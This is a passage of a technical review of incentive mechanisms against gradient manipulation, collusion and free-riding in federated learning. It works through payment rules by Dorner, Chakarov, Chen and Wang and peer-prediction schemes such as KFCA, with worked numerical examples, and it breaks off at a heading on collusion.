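The threshold of 1/80 assumes that one unit of a rival's error is worth one unit of money to a firm. If a firm values the harm k times as much, its gain from noise of variance 1 is 0.01k, and C has to exceed k/80. The server doesn't know k, because a firm's profit from a rival's bad model depends on its market and the firm has no reason to reveal it.

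Guessing too low makes the penalty useless. Both the gain and the penalty are proportional to the variance of the noise, so if adding a little noise is profitable, adding more increases the profit. With k = 1 and C = 0.01, each unit of variance gains a cheating client 0.01 and adds 0.008 to its penalty, so the client will keep adding noise until the other clients stop trusting the average or the server refuses the update.

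A very large C would deter cheating, but it also makes honest clients' payments vary more by chance. If each retailer's sample mean is normally distributed, the standard deviation of an honest client's net payment is about 1.33Cs² with ten clients. At C = 1/80 that is 0.017s², far less than the 0.9s² by which collaboration reduces the client's squared error. If the server sets C = 1.25 to guard against a rival with k = 100, the standard deviation rises to 1.67s². For a client that values each unit of error at one unit of money, typical swings in payment would then be nearly twice the benefit of joining. The client's expected net payment is still zero, but a cautious firm might decline to join.

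Clients must also be able to pay the penalty. Suppose s² = 1, C = 0.025 and each client has deposited 1 with the server. Noise of variance 50 costs a client its whole deposit. If the server can't collect more than that, more noise adds nothing to what the client pays, and beyond a variance of 100 the client gains more from harming its rivals than it loses. The server could use a crude filter to reject any update whose penalty would exceed the deposit, and leave the penalty to deal with moderate manipulation. An honest client's penalty averages only 0.0225 here before redistribution, so the filter would hardly ever reject an honest update.

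Collusion is a more serious weakness. Dorner and colleagues don't prove that their mechanism resists it, though they expect it to withstand small coalitions. A large coalition can reduce its members' penalties by pulling the average towards its own false updates. Suppose several of the ten clients agree to add the same random noise, which each can later subtract from the average. Under the paper's reward and penalty formulas, the smallest C that makes this unprofitable rises steeply with the number of colluding clients.

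| Colluding clients out of 10 | C needed to deter them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | no value is enough |

Deterring two colluders among ten clients takes a penalty more than five times the single-client threshold. When five collude, the average lies halfway between them and the honest clients, so both groups pay the same penalty and the payments cancel. When six collude, the honest clients end up paying the colluders. A penalty based on distance from the average therefore needs an honest majority once clients can coordinate, just as a filter does. One firm with several accounts can coordinate perfectly, so the server's operator has to know that the ten clients are ten separate firms.

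### Comparison with Byzantine error rates

When the assumptions hold, every client at the honest equilibrium has a squared error of s²/N, the same as if no client had a reason to cheat. Even the best possible filter can't match this if a fixed share of the clients is Byzantine. In the earlier example of 100,000 clients, a tenth of them Byzantine, false updates contribute about 0.01 to the error and sampling only 0.0003. With the penalty, only the sampling error remains, even though all 100,000 clients would have cheated without it.

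Dorner and colleagues attribute the difference to modelling the clients' incentives. Their comparison is for clients whose data come from one distribution, and it doesn't show that their aggregation rule is more robust. The server still takes a plain average, so one malicious client among the 100,000 could control the result if it didn't care about money.

The penalty is paid to the victims of an attack, but it covers only a small part of their loss. When one of ten clients adds noise of variance 1, it pays 0.8C, and the other nine get 0.089C each. At C = 1/80, the level that deters the attack, each victim gets 0.0011, about a ninth of the 0.01 by which its squared error rises. Fully compensating a client with λ = 1 would require C = 0.1125, nine times the deterrent level.

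### Punishing with noise instead of money

Some consortia can't make payments among their members, or have members who don't value money and model quality on one scale. For these, Dorner and colleagues propose that the server punish suspicious clients by returning less accurate estimates to them. Client i receives the average plus random noise with variance C‖m_i − m̄‖², so the estimate gets worse as the client's update m_i gets farther from the average m̄. Kim and colleagues treat the information that a server discloses as a policy choice alongside evaluation, rewards and audits, and Dorner and colleagues' scheme uses that choice as the penalty.

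With ten clients and λ = 1, C must again exceed 1/80 to work. In general, it must exceed 1/(λ(N − 1)² − 1), so the penalty must be stronger for clients that care less about their own error. With ten clients and λ = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.14.

Noise is a more wasteful punishment than money. Honest updates also differ from the average, so honest clients get noisy estimates too, and the server can't compensate them by passing their lost accuracy to somebody else. They respond by giving some weight to their own data, and their best choice is w = C/(1 + C). Their squared error is then

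s²(C + 1/N)/(1 + C),

which is always larger than the s²/N of the version with payments.

Earlier versions of the paper also contained a mistake in this result, because the theorem was missing an assumption. Dorner and colleagues discovered it when they used a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A client that sets w = 1 ignores whatever the server returns, so noise in the server's reply can't hurt it. Its squared error is s² no matter what it sends, and it can add unlimited noise to ruin everyone else's estimate. With N = 10, λ = 1 and C = 0.025, this strategy raises the client's error from 0.122s² to s². The client still gains overall once its noise has a variance of about 90s², if the others keep to their equilibrium strategies.

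The corrected theorem requires every client's w to stay below

1 − 1/√(Cλ(N − 1)²(1 + C)).

A larger C raises this cap towards 1, so the theorem covers clients willing to rely more on their own data, but it also means more noise for honest clients. For ten clients with λ = 1, the trade-off is as follows:

| C | Cap on w | Honest client's w | Honest client's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.122s² |
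| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.182s² |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.55s² |

Honest averaging without any mechanism would give 0.1s². At C = 0.025 the clients keep nearly all the benefit of collaborating, but the guarantee holds only if no client would put more than 31 per cent of the weight on its own data. At C = 1 the guarantee covers almost any client, but the clients lose half of that benefit.

The server can't enforce the cap, because w describes what a client does privately with the estimate after receiving it. Dorner and colleagues suggest that a firm might respect the cap voluntarily if it is committed to improving its own estimate at least a little. A firm that joined to get a better model plausibly has that commitment, but one that joined to sabotage its rivals doesn't. The version with payments avoids this problem because a client owes the penalty whatever it does with the average.

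### Training over many rounds

When training lasts many rounds, a false update changes the model that every later update depends on. Dorner and colleagues extend the penalty to stochastic gradient descent, in which each client estimates the gradient from a sample of its data. The server charges client i C_t‖m_i − m̄‖² in every round t and redistributes the money as before. A client's reward can now be any function of all the clients' final losses, as long as small changes in the losses cause only proportionately small changes in the reward.

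Theorem 6.1 no longer promises complete honesty. It promises that a rational client will keep the size of its noise (the square root of its variance) below any limit a that the server chooses, provided that

C_t ≥ 8·L·L_U·N / (a(N − 2)μ√(T + η)).

Here L measures how steeply the loss can change with the model's parameters, L_U how strongly a firm's reward responds to the losses, and μ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. T is the number of rounds and η is a constant in the step-size schedule. Halving the permitted noise doubles the required penalty. Training for four times as many rounds roughly halves the penalty needed per round, because each round has less influence on the final model.

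A firm may still gain from adding a little noise, because the proof only bounds the gain in proportion to the size of the noise, while the penalty grows with its square. Suppose noise of size x gains a firm at most 0.1x and incurs a penalty of x². Any x above 0.1 leaves the firm worse off, but a smaller x might not. Doubling the penalty to 2x² lowers this limit to 0.05. The limit never reaches zero, but the remaining noise does little damage. After T rounds, the model's expected excess loss is of order (1 + M + a²)/(NT), plus a term that shrinks as 1/T², where M bounds the natural randomness of the gradients. The a² term comes from the remaining noise and is the only part of this expression that disappears when clients are honest.

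The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which rules out neural networks. It also assumes that each client uses fresh data in every round, and that all clients' gradients are equally noisy, so that honest payments cancel. The server must also know L, L_U and μ to set the penalty. L_U raises the same difficulty as k, because it depends on how much a firm profits from its rivals' losses.

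The restriction on attacks may matter most in practice. Clients can only add random noise, and they must fix the amount for every round before training starts. A real firm could watch the model develop and choose when to attack, or push in one direction throughout. Suppose a model is the sum of 100 updates. Random noise of size 1 in each round typically moves the sum by about 10, because the pushes partly cancel, while a steady push of size 1 moves it by 100. Both attacks have the same expected penalty. Dorner and colleagues leave out steady pushes because their effect depends on the direction and on the current model. They argue that at an equilibrium, a server free to shift its own estimate would cancel any fixed push that made the model worse, but the server could do this only if it knew the direction of the push.

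### Experiments on handwriting and tweets

Since the theory doesn't cover neural networks, Dorner and colleagues tested the penalty on two of them. One learned to recognise handwritten characters from FeMNIST, a dataset of about 818,000 examples by 3,597 writers. The other classified the sentiment of tweets. Each writer or Twitter user acted as a client, and each of the 10,650 training rounds used three randomly chosen clients. Without manipulation, the models reached 86 per cent accuracy on FeMNIST and 68 per cent on Twitter.

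A third of the clients then added noise to their gradients while the rest stayed honest. A cheating client's reward was the final model's loss on test data, minus the client's own penalties, plus its share of other clients' penalties. The reward didn't depend on the quality of the client's own model, so these clients wanted only to do damage. Adding more noise raised their reward when there was no penalty, but with a large enough C, their best choice was to add almost none.

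On FeMNIST, noise at level 9 raised the loss by 0.042, and C = 0.00005 was enough to make it unprofitable. Even at four times that penalty, C = 0.0002, 90 per cent of honest clients paid less than 0.006 in total, about a seventh of the damage that the penalty prevented. The result was worse on Twitter, where the model was more sensitive and needed a larger penalty. Noise at level 5 raised the loss by 0.079, and at C = 0.002, the largest value tested, 90 per cent of honest clients paid less than 0.034, a limit equal to over 40 per cent of the damage.

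These payments are averages over ten training runs, which smooths out the luck of any single run. A real consortium trains its model only once, so some honest firms would probably pay more than these figures suggest. A FeMNIST writer also took part in only about nine of the 10,650 rounds. Ten firms that took part in every round would make far more payments, though the server could use a smaller C in each round. Results at noise levels above 6, including the increase of 0.042, also call for some caution because some FeMNIST runs in that range regularly produced invalid gradients.

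The FeMNIST experiment was in one respect a harder test than the theory, because about 1,200 writers added noise at once. Each benefited from the damage that all of them did but was penalized only for its own noise, so it had much more to gain than a writer acting alone. But their noise was independent, so the experiment provides little evidence about a coalition whose members coordinate to shift the average.

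Dorner and colleagues also replaced the average with the median on FeMNIST. The median weakened the effect of a given amount of noise, but cheating clients could do as much damage as before by adding more, so they still benefited from manipulation. When the server also charged clients for their distance from the median, adding noise stopped being profitable. The experiment supports combining a robust rule, which reduces the harm from each false update, with a penalty, which removes the reason to send a larger one.

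### Payments between neighbours, without a server

The closest successor, *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026), moves the payments from the server to the clients. It considers a network in which each client exchanges model parameters only with its neighbours. Clients can add noise, as in the earlier game, but they can also enlarge their gradients to pull the shared model towards their own data.

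After each round, every pair of neighbours compares how abruptly their models have changed course. For each of the two, they calculate

‖θ_{t+1} − 2θ_t + θ_{t−1}‖²,

where θ_t is that client's model in round t. If a parameter moves from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.6, the value is zero because both steps are the same. If it moves from 1.0 to 1.3 to 2.0, the second step is 0.4 longer than the first and the value is 0.16. The client with the larger value pays the other the difference, multiplied by a coefficient C_t. Both hold the numbers, so each can check the bill, and the payments sum to zero without anyone to collect them.

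Chen and Wang criticise the earlier penalty for leaving a small incentive to cheat in every round, which can add up without limit. Their own scheme changes the payment coefficient over time so that the incentive fades to zero and a client's total gain from cheating stays finite however long training lasts. They prove that the model converges to the exact optimum for convex losses, without requiring strong convexity. They also object to a condition in Theorem 6.1 on how often the server has to pull the model back into its permitted range, but the current version of the theorem doesn't include that condition.

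Chen and Wang note that a stronger guarantee of honesty requires larger payments, which may make some clients unwilling to take part. They exclude malicious clients altogether, and point out that a malicious client could earn money by always using very small gradients, since its neighbours would then tend to have larger values and pay it. They argue that a rational client wouldn't do this because its own model would suffer, but that argument holds only for a firm that wants the model more than the payments.

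The experiments used FeMNIST and next-character prediction on Shakespeare's plays. Five clients formed a ring, and two of them manipulated their gradients. A large enough payment coefficient made honesty the best choice for those two, and the payments prevented much of the loss in accuracy. This shows that the mechanism can work on neural networks, but not how it would perform in a large network of clients or against neighbours who collude.

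Other recent work returns to peer prediction, the source of the original penalty. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) tests paying clients who fine-tune language models for agreeing with each other. None of the attacks tested earned more than honest reporting.

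## Payments when clients' data differ

Dorner and colleagues recommend their penalty only for firms whose data plausibly come from a common distribution. Chakarov and colleagues study clients whose data differ. These clients don't compete or wish to harm one another, but each wants the shared model to fit its own data, and that alone gives them a reason to send false updates. In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, clients could only enlarge their gradients. The second, from March 2025, also lets them add noise.

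### Pulling the model towards one's own data

The paper's simplest example has four clients and a model with one parameter, x. Client 1's loss is x², which is lowest at x = 0. Client 3's loss is 3(x − 2)² + 2, which is lowest at x = 2. The server minimises the average of the four losses, and if every client is honest, training converges to x = 1.25.

Suppose client 1 sends three times its true gradient in every round. This has the same effect as adding two more clients with client 1's data, and the model settles at 0.9375 instead of 1.25. Client 1's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while client 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. Clients 2 and 4 also gain a little because they prefer values below 1.25, but the average loss still rises by 0.15.

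Client 3 can bring the model back to 1.25 by multiplying its own gradient by about 2.1, which gives client 1 a reason to raise its gradient further. If both keep raising their gradients by the same factor, the model approaches 1.5, where their pulls cancel, and clients 2 and 4 have almost no influence.

Clients gain from this kind of manipulation only if their data differ by more than chance. Chakarov and colleagues show this with clients who each want to know their own mean but receive the average of everyone's reports. Suppose ten retailers each report one noisy figure with variance 20, and the regional mean is 10. A retailer whose true mean is 12 has an expected squared error of 6 if it reports honestly. It can cut this to about 3.05 by multiplying its figure by 2.34. But a retailer whose true mean is 10.1 gains nothing by exaggerating, because the extra noise in the average would outweigh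 the small correction.

Chen and Wang calculate the long-run effect of scaling up gradients when clients estimate means by gradient descent. If one of N clients multiplies its gradients by a, its squared error falls to (N/(a + N − 1))² times what it would be if the client reported honestly. With ten clients, multiplying by 3 cuts the client's squared error by 31 per cent, and multiplying by 11 cuts it by 75 per cent.

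### Charging for the size of an update

Since these manipulations make updates larger, Chakarov and colleagues charge for size. In round t, client i pays

C_t × (‖m_i‖² − the average of ‖m_j‖² over the other clients),

where m_i is the client's update, ‖m_i‖ is its length and C_t is a constant set by the server. A negative result means that the client receives money. As in Dorner and colleagues' scheme, the others share each client's charge equally and the payments sum to zero, but the charge depends on an update's length instead of its distance from the average.

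At x = 1 in the four-client example, the honest gradients are 2, 0, −6 and 1. The table shows what each client pays in that round.

| Client | Honest gradient | Payment if all are honest | Payment if client 1 triples its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −8.33C | 23.67C |
| 2 | 0 | −13.67C | −24.33C |
| 3 | −6 | 34.33C | 23.67C |
| 4 | 1 | −12.33C | −23.00C |

Client 1 loses 32C by tripling its gradient, because it pays 23.67C instead of receiving 8.33C. But client 3 pays 34.33C even when everyone is honest, only because its data are unusual. When client 1 cheats, clients 1 and 3 pay the same amount, because client 1 falsely reports 6, client 3 honestly reports −6, and the rule ignores direction.

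How large does C have to be? Consider a single small training step with learning rate γ (the factor by which the server multiplies the average gradient before changing the model). If a client with gradient g sends a·g, its update lowers its own loss by about γag²/N and costs it Ca²g². The best multiplier is therefore

a = γ/(2NC).

This formula doesn't contain g, so the same value, C = γ/(2N), makes honesty the best choice for every client. For the four clients with γ = 0.1, that value is 0.0125.

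### The cost of stricter honesty

Because real training has many steps and a client cares about the final model, the server can't calculate exactly how much a client gains from a false update. The theorem therefore uses an upper limit on the gain. Suppose that lengthening an update by d can raise the client's final reward by at most Kd. Lengthening a gradient of length g by d raises the charge by C(d² + 2dg), which is at least Cd². A client therefore loses money if it lengthens its update by more than K/C. If the server wants to keep every client within ε of its true gradient, it can set C = K/ε.

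In the paper's first version, this gives

C_t = √(2𝒞_t) · γ_t · L / (Nε).

L limits how steeply a client's loss can change with the parameters, and 𝒞_t limits how much a disturbance in round t can grow by the end of training. If the other clients are honest, a client's best response stays within a typical distance ε of its true gradient in every round. Honesty is also approximately incentive compatible, with a margin proportional to ε.

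The theorem again assumes a strongly convex loss. It also requires a very large C_t early in long training runs. The required C_t depends on the square root of the growth limit 𝒞_t, which is a product with one factor for each remaining round. Each factor is close to 2 when the learning rate is small, so the required C_t is about 1,000 times larger with 20 rounds to go than in the last round, and about 10¹⁵ times larger with 100 rounds to go.

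No server could charge such amounts. They probably grow so large because of the proof rather than the clients' real incentives, since later steps on a strongly convex loss tend to shrink an early disturbance. In Dorner and colleagues' theorem, longer training reduces the penalty needed per round. Chen and Wang object that the upper limit on the total gain from cheating grows without bound here too.

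Heterogeneity enters through the honest clients' payments. Chakarov and colleagues measure it with two numbers. The squared length of any client's true gradient differs from that of the average gradient by at most ζ², and the variances of any two clients' gradient noise differ by at most ρ². A client's total expected payment is then at most

(√2 · L · G / (Nε)) × (ε² + 2ε(HR + σ) + 2ζ² + ρ²).

Here G is the sum of γ_t√𝒞_t over all rounds, H limits how fast the gradients change, R is the width of the permitted parameter range and σ² limits the gradient noise. The bound as printed in the paper omits the ε in the first denominator, although C_t contains it. The omission matters because the charge for unusual data is proportional to (2ζ² + ρ²)/ε, so a server that demands ten times more precise honesty raises that charge tenfold.

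What does the model gain in return? The paper's convergence theorem limits the expected excess loss after T rounds to

16H(ε² + M + M_V ζ²) / (3Nm²(η + T)),

plus terms of order 1/(NT) and 1/T². The constant m measures how strongly the loss curves, and η belongs to the learning-rate schedule. M and M_V describe the noise in honest gradients, whose variance is at most M plus M_V times the squared length of the true gradient. Differences between clients therefore slow training only if longer gradients are also noisier.

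Suppose M = 1 and M_V = 0. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 cuts the bracket from 2 to 1.01, which nearly halves the bound's main term. Reducing ε again to 0.01 improves that term by only about 1 per cent. Each reduction multiplies the charge for unusual data by ten, so a server should stop reducing ε once the remaining manipulation is small compared with ordinary noise.

However, the convergence proof has a gap. It uses a lemma that assumes gradients are correct on average, but a client that always enlarges its gradient pushes the model in a consistent direction. If every client's push stays within ε, the model may settle at a point with an excess loss of up to ε²/(2m), which further training won't remove. In the example with four clients, training still converges after client 1 triples its gradient, but to 0.9375 instead of 1.25.

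### Why an honest outlier might leave

With C = 0.0125 and γ = 0.1, the honest step moves the model from x = 1 to x = 1.075. Client 3's loss falls by 0.43 and it pays 0.43, so it gains nothing overall if it values a unit of loss at one unit of money. Client 1's loss rises by 0.16, and it receives 0.10.

These payments don't shrink as the model improves. At the shared optimum of 1.25, the average gradient is zero, but client 3's own gradient is still −4.5 and client 1's is 2.5. Client 3 would pay about 17C a round, and can predict this before joining.

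Charging client 3 can be defended because it has more influence on the model than any other client. Without its gradients, the other three would settle at x = 0.5. The payments compensate clients who must accept a model that suits them less well, which may be a reasonable arrangement if the four clients are firms of equal standing.

But if client 3 is the only hospital treating a rare disease, the consortium needs its influence. If the hospital leaves, the model moves from 1.25 to 0.5, more than twice as far as client 1 moved it by cheating, and its loss on the hospital's data rises from 3.69 to 8.75. A payment rule that stops the manipulation but drives out this client makes the model worse.

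Chakarov and colleagues' theorems bound what clients pay but don't establish that every honest client prefers to join. The example can't settle this question, because its clients know their own losses exactly and would each do better alone. Real clients join because their own data are scarce and noisy. Joining benefits a client if it gains more from other people's data than it loses through the compromise in the model and the payments.

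Clients with little data also pay more. The expected squared length of a gradient estimate is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. A client with a true gradient of 2 and a noise variance of 12 pays for 16 units on average. If it averages four examples per round instead of one, the variance falls to 3 and it pays for 7. The rule therefore usefully rewards clients for computing more accurate gradients, but it also charges a small clinic more for having few patients.

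The measure of heterogeneity also means that two clients with gradients of 5 and −5 owe each other nothing, although their gradients would move the model in opposite directions. A client pays if it is further from the shared model than the rest. A consortium could subsidise such a client from outside funds, but it would have to decide which clients deserve a subsidy without seeing their data.

### Updates that are too small or point the wrong way

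The incentive guarantee assumes that clients can multiply a gradient only by a number whose absolute value is at least 1, so they can't shrink it.

Without this restriction, the rule would pay clients for sending a zero update, which they can do without computing a gradient. At x = 1, client 3 would receive 1.67C for a zero update instead of paying 34.33C for an honest one, and client 1 would receive 12.33C instead of 8.33C.

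A client that wants a good model still has a reason to contribute. If client 3 sent zeros throughout training, the model would settle at 0.5, just as if client 3 had left. But this reason weakens in a large group. With a thousand clients, one client's gradients hardly affect the model, while skipping training saves that client as much computation as it would in a small group.

Partial contributions are a problem even when computing is free. In the single-step calculation the best multiplier is γ/(2NC), so doubling C from the right value, γ/(2N), makes every client want to send half its gradient. If they all did, the model would move in roughly the same direction but learn more slowly. The theorem guarantees honesty among clients who can only exaggerate, but it requires a much larger C, about 283 times γ/(2N) in the final round with L = 10 and ε = 0.1. With that C, clients who can shrink their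 gradients would send about a third of one per cent of them, so nearly all of these clients would free-ride.

Reversing a gradient also doesn't increase a client's charge, because an update of −2 has the same length as one of 2. A client that cares only about its own loss has no reason to do this. But Chakarov and colleagues extend their result to clients who benefit when others do badly, and such a client could push the model the wrong way without paying more. For these competitors, the guarantee therefore holds only if clients keep the correct sign.

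The server needs a separate mechanism for clients who send too little. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a penalty system against free-riding. They argue that earlier mechanisms fail because a client can avoid contributing by giving the server false information, so they design theirs to make truthful reporting worthwhile too. Combining this system with the charge for size would require care, because the server would pay a client for computing a gradient but charge it for sending a large one.

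### Experiments, and payments combined with the median

Chakarov and colleagues tested their rule on neural networks, which their theory doesn't cover, using the FeMNIST, Twitter and Shakespeare tasks. For each task, they grouped the dataset's users into three clients, one that manipulated its updates and two that were honest. They repeated each experiment ten times.

The payments removed the incentive to manipulate on all three tasks, though on Twitter the manipulating client gained little even without them. This is probably because large groups of Twitter users write similar tweets, so no group has much reason to pull the model towards its own data. Deterring clients who only want a model that suits them can therefore require almost no penalty on this dataset, although Dorner and colleagues needed a large one there to deter competitors.

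The rule also worked with federated averaging, the usual practice in federated learning, in which each client takes several training steps before sending the total change. The theorems cover only the simpler protocol with one gradient per round. All the experiments used three clients, so each controlled a third of the average, far more than in a large federation. Only one client manipulated at a time, so the experiments show whether honesty is the best response to honest partners. They don't show what happens when several clients exaggerate or when an outlier is free to leave.

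When Chakarov and colleagues also replaced the average with the coordinate-wise median, the payments again made manipulation unprofitable, as they did in Dorner and colleagues' test of the same combination.

But for clients with unusual data, the combination may be worse than either method alone. In the four-client example, the median gradient is the mean of the middle two. Client 1's gradient is already the highest, so tripling it doesn't change the median. But client 3's gradient is always the lowest, so it has no effect on the median either.

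| Arrangement | Where the model settles | Client 3's loss | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all honest | 1.25 | 3.69 | 0 |
| Average, client 1 triples its gradient | 0.9375 | 5.39 | 0.15 |
| Median, whether or not client 1 cheats | 0.75 | 6.69 | 0.38 |
| Average, client 3 has left | 0.5 | 8.75 | 0.84 |

The median does more harm here than the manipulation it blocks. If the server also charges for size, client 3 pays about 55C a round at x = 0.75 for gradients that the median ignores. A consortium with one important outlier would do better to keep the average and accept some exaggeration. The median would do much less harm in a consortium whose clients have similar data.

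### Later work on clients who differ

Chen and Wang's scheme penalises unusual clients less in the long run, because neighbours pay each other for abrupt changes in their gradients, not for large gradients. A client whose gradients consistently point in an unusual direction changes them very little, and Chen and Wang prove that an honest client's expected payment per round falls to zero.

The total payment may still grow without limit. The payment coefficient grows during training, and their upper bound on the payment per round falls more slowly than 1/t^(1/3), so the sum of these bounds over the rounds has no finite limit. The method also converges more slowly. For strongly convex losses, the squared error in the parameters falls as 1/T^v, with v between 1/2 and 2/3, whereas Chakarov and colleagues' bound on the excess loss falls as 1/T.

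*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that want to estimate several quantities and can help one another because their costs of sampling each quantity differ. Suppose two hospitals each need ten records of disease A and ten of disease B. One can collect A for 1 a record and B for 10, and the other has the opposite costs. Alone, each spends 110. If each collects only its cheap disease and shares the records, each spends 10.

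Each hospital would then be tempted to invent the records it shares. Clinton and colleagues design their mechanism to make clients contribute truthfully and to leave each one better off than if it worked alone. In such an exchange, a hospital with rare patients has valuable data to trade, whereas under the charge for size, its unusual data only raises what it pays. But Clinton and colleagues study how to estimate means from samples, which is much simpler than training a shared neural network.

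Even clients who never falsify data may not settle on a stable arrangement. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies how much data clients choose to contribute when each wants to reach a target accuracy while contributing as little as possible. A client's accuracy depends on which other clients contribute, as well as how much they contribute. A rural clinic may learn more from fifty records from a similar clinic than from a thousand from a city hospital.

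Procaccia and colleagues show that such a game may have no Nash equilibrium in which each client picks a definite amount. When equilibria exist, even the best one can cost arbitrarily more than a cooperative plan. A coordinator could try to assign contributions instead, but finding the lowest-cost assignment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

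## Paying clients for agreement when there is no test set

Under Chakarov and colleagues' rule, a client can earn money by sending a zero update. To pay for useful work instead, a server has to estimate each update's value, which it could do by measuring how much the update improves the model on a representative test set. But Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning*, point out that such a set is rarely available, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will be used on. They propose paying each client according to how well its update agrees with other clients' updates.

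### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Paying clients for agreement is known as peer prediction, the idea behind Dorner and colleagues' penalty. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 for opinions that nobody can verify. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits their mechanism as the first to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verification, so that anyone who lies while the others are honest earns less. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) note in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that always giving the same answer, as Belenkiy and colleagues' lazy contractors do, can also be an equilibrium and can pay more than honesty.

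Dasgupta and Ghosh solve this problem for yes-or-no questions by giving each worker several tasks. Suppose two workers check photographs for offensive content, and 70 per cent of the photographs are clean. The mechanism pays 1 when their answers match on the same photograph and deducts 1 when their answers match on two unrelated photographs. If both workers label everything clean without looking, their answers always match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Two careful workers who are always right also match on every shared photograph, but they match on unrelated ones only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so they earn 0.42 on average.

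### Turning an update into yes-or-no answers

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, by Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, applies this payment to model updates under the name KFCA. Each parameter counts as a task, and the client's answer is the direction in which it wants to move that parameter. One round works as follows:

1. Each client trains the model and sends its update. The server notes the sign of every entry, so an update of (0.02, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (+, −, +).
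2. The server randomly chooses some bonus parameters and two separate sets of penalty parameters.
3. For each bonus parameter, it pays the client 1 if a peer reported the same sign.
4. It then takes the client's sign on a random parameter from the first penalty set and the peer's sign on a random parameter from the second, and deducts 1 if they match.
5. It averages the results over all bonus parameters and over several peers.

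Clients don't know in advance which parameters will earn a bonus, so they can't treat those differently.

Suppose the right direction for each parameter is equally likely to be up or down, and two clients each find it with probability 0.8, independently of each other. Their signs match when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), so they match with probability 0.68. One client's sign on one parameter matches the other's sign on an unrelated parameter half the time. The average reward is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.

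| Client | Peer | Matches on the same parameter | Client's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Reverses every sign | Honest | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Always reports + | Honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reverses every sign | Reverses every sign | 0.68 | 0.18 |

A free-rider that sends random signs also earns nothing, so training is worthwhile if the server pays enough per point to cover its cost. If a point is worth 100 and training costs 10, an honest client earns 18 and is 8 better off than a free-rider. But Witt and colleagues show that the reward shrinks in proportion to how often the client's peers train. If they train only half the time, the honest client earns 9, which is less than training costs, so it does better to stop training too.

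The server also has to fund the rewards. In Dorner and colleagues' scheme the clients' payments sum to zero, whereas ten honest clients under KFCA earn 1.8 points in total every round. The server could cover this by charging each client the average reward of the others. Because agreement raises both clients' rewards, it would also raise the charge to each, removing a ninth of the incentive in a group of ten. Honest clients would then earn nothing on average, and would take part only if they wanted the model.

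### Why the older rule pays a client that reverses every sign

Plain matching can reward false answers when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose two people label photographs of animals, and one is more likely to answer "monkey" when the other answers "ape". Both can then earn more by writing "monkey" for either animal, because answers that would have differed now match. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) removes this incentive with a rule called Correlated Agreement, which counts two answers as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would predict.

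For answers a and b, the excess over chance is

Δ(a, b) = P(a, b) − P(a)P(b),

where P(a, b) is the probability that the first client gets a and the second gets b on the same task. Plain matching is safe if Δ is positive whenever a and b are the same and negative whenever they differ. In the example, both clients get + on 34 per cent of parameters, against 25 per cent by chance, so Δ(+, +) is 0.09. Δ(−, −) is also 0.09, and the two add up to the honest reward of 0.18. Δ(+, −) is −0.09.

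This condition often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues checked it on 104 questions from online courses in which students graded one another's work. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. The condition is much weaker when there are only two possible answers. Two clients meet it if each finds the right sign more than half the time.

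KFCA therefore goes back to plain matching. Shnayder and colleagues had already proved that plain matching works under the sign condition, so KFCA's contribution is mainly to apply it to federated learning. A second version of KFCA compares the labels that clients' models predict on a shared public dataset. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, had used Correlated Agreement in the same setting. With ten or a hundred possible labels, similar classes could break the sign condition again.

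Witt and colleagues criticise Correlated Agreement for paying a client that reverses every answer. Whether it does so depends on how the server learns which answers go together. If the server knows from the start that + goes with + and − with −, Correlated Agreement is the same as plain matching, and a lone client that reverses its signs earns −0.18. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states the general condition for strict honesty, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations.

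Lv and colleagues instead estimate the correlations from the reports, separately for each pair of clients, because clients' data differ. When one client in a pair reverses its signs, its + usually coincides with the other's −, so the server counts + and − as a match. The two clients' signs differ on 68 per cent of shared parameters and on half of unrelated ones, so the manipulator earns the full 0.18. In Witt and colleagues' test of such an attack, the older rule kept paying the manipulator in full, while KFCA gave it a lower reward.

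The mistake can also damage the model, because Lv and colleagues use the scores to weight the average. A client with score Q gets a weight proportional to exp(αQ), with α = 10 in their tests on handwritten digits. This worked well against free-riders. When up to a fifth of the clients sent random updates, each of those clients got a weight close to zero, compared with 0.05 under an equal average of 20 clients. With no free-riders, accuracy was 94.2 per cent, against 94.6 per cent for ordinary averaging. But a client that reversed its signs would keep its full weight. If the server used KFCA's score in the same formula, a manipulator scoring −0.18 would get about a thirty-seventh of the weight of an honest client scoring 0.18.

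The published KFCA algorithm averages all the updates, whatever their scores, so a manipulative client willing to lose money still affects the model.

### Collusion and the honest majority

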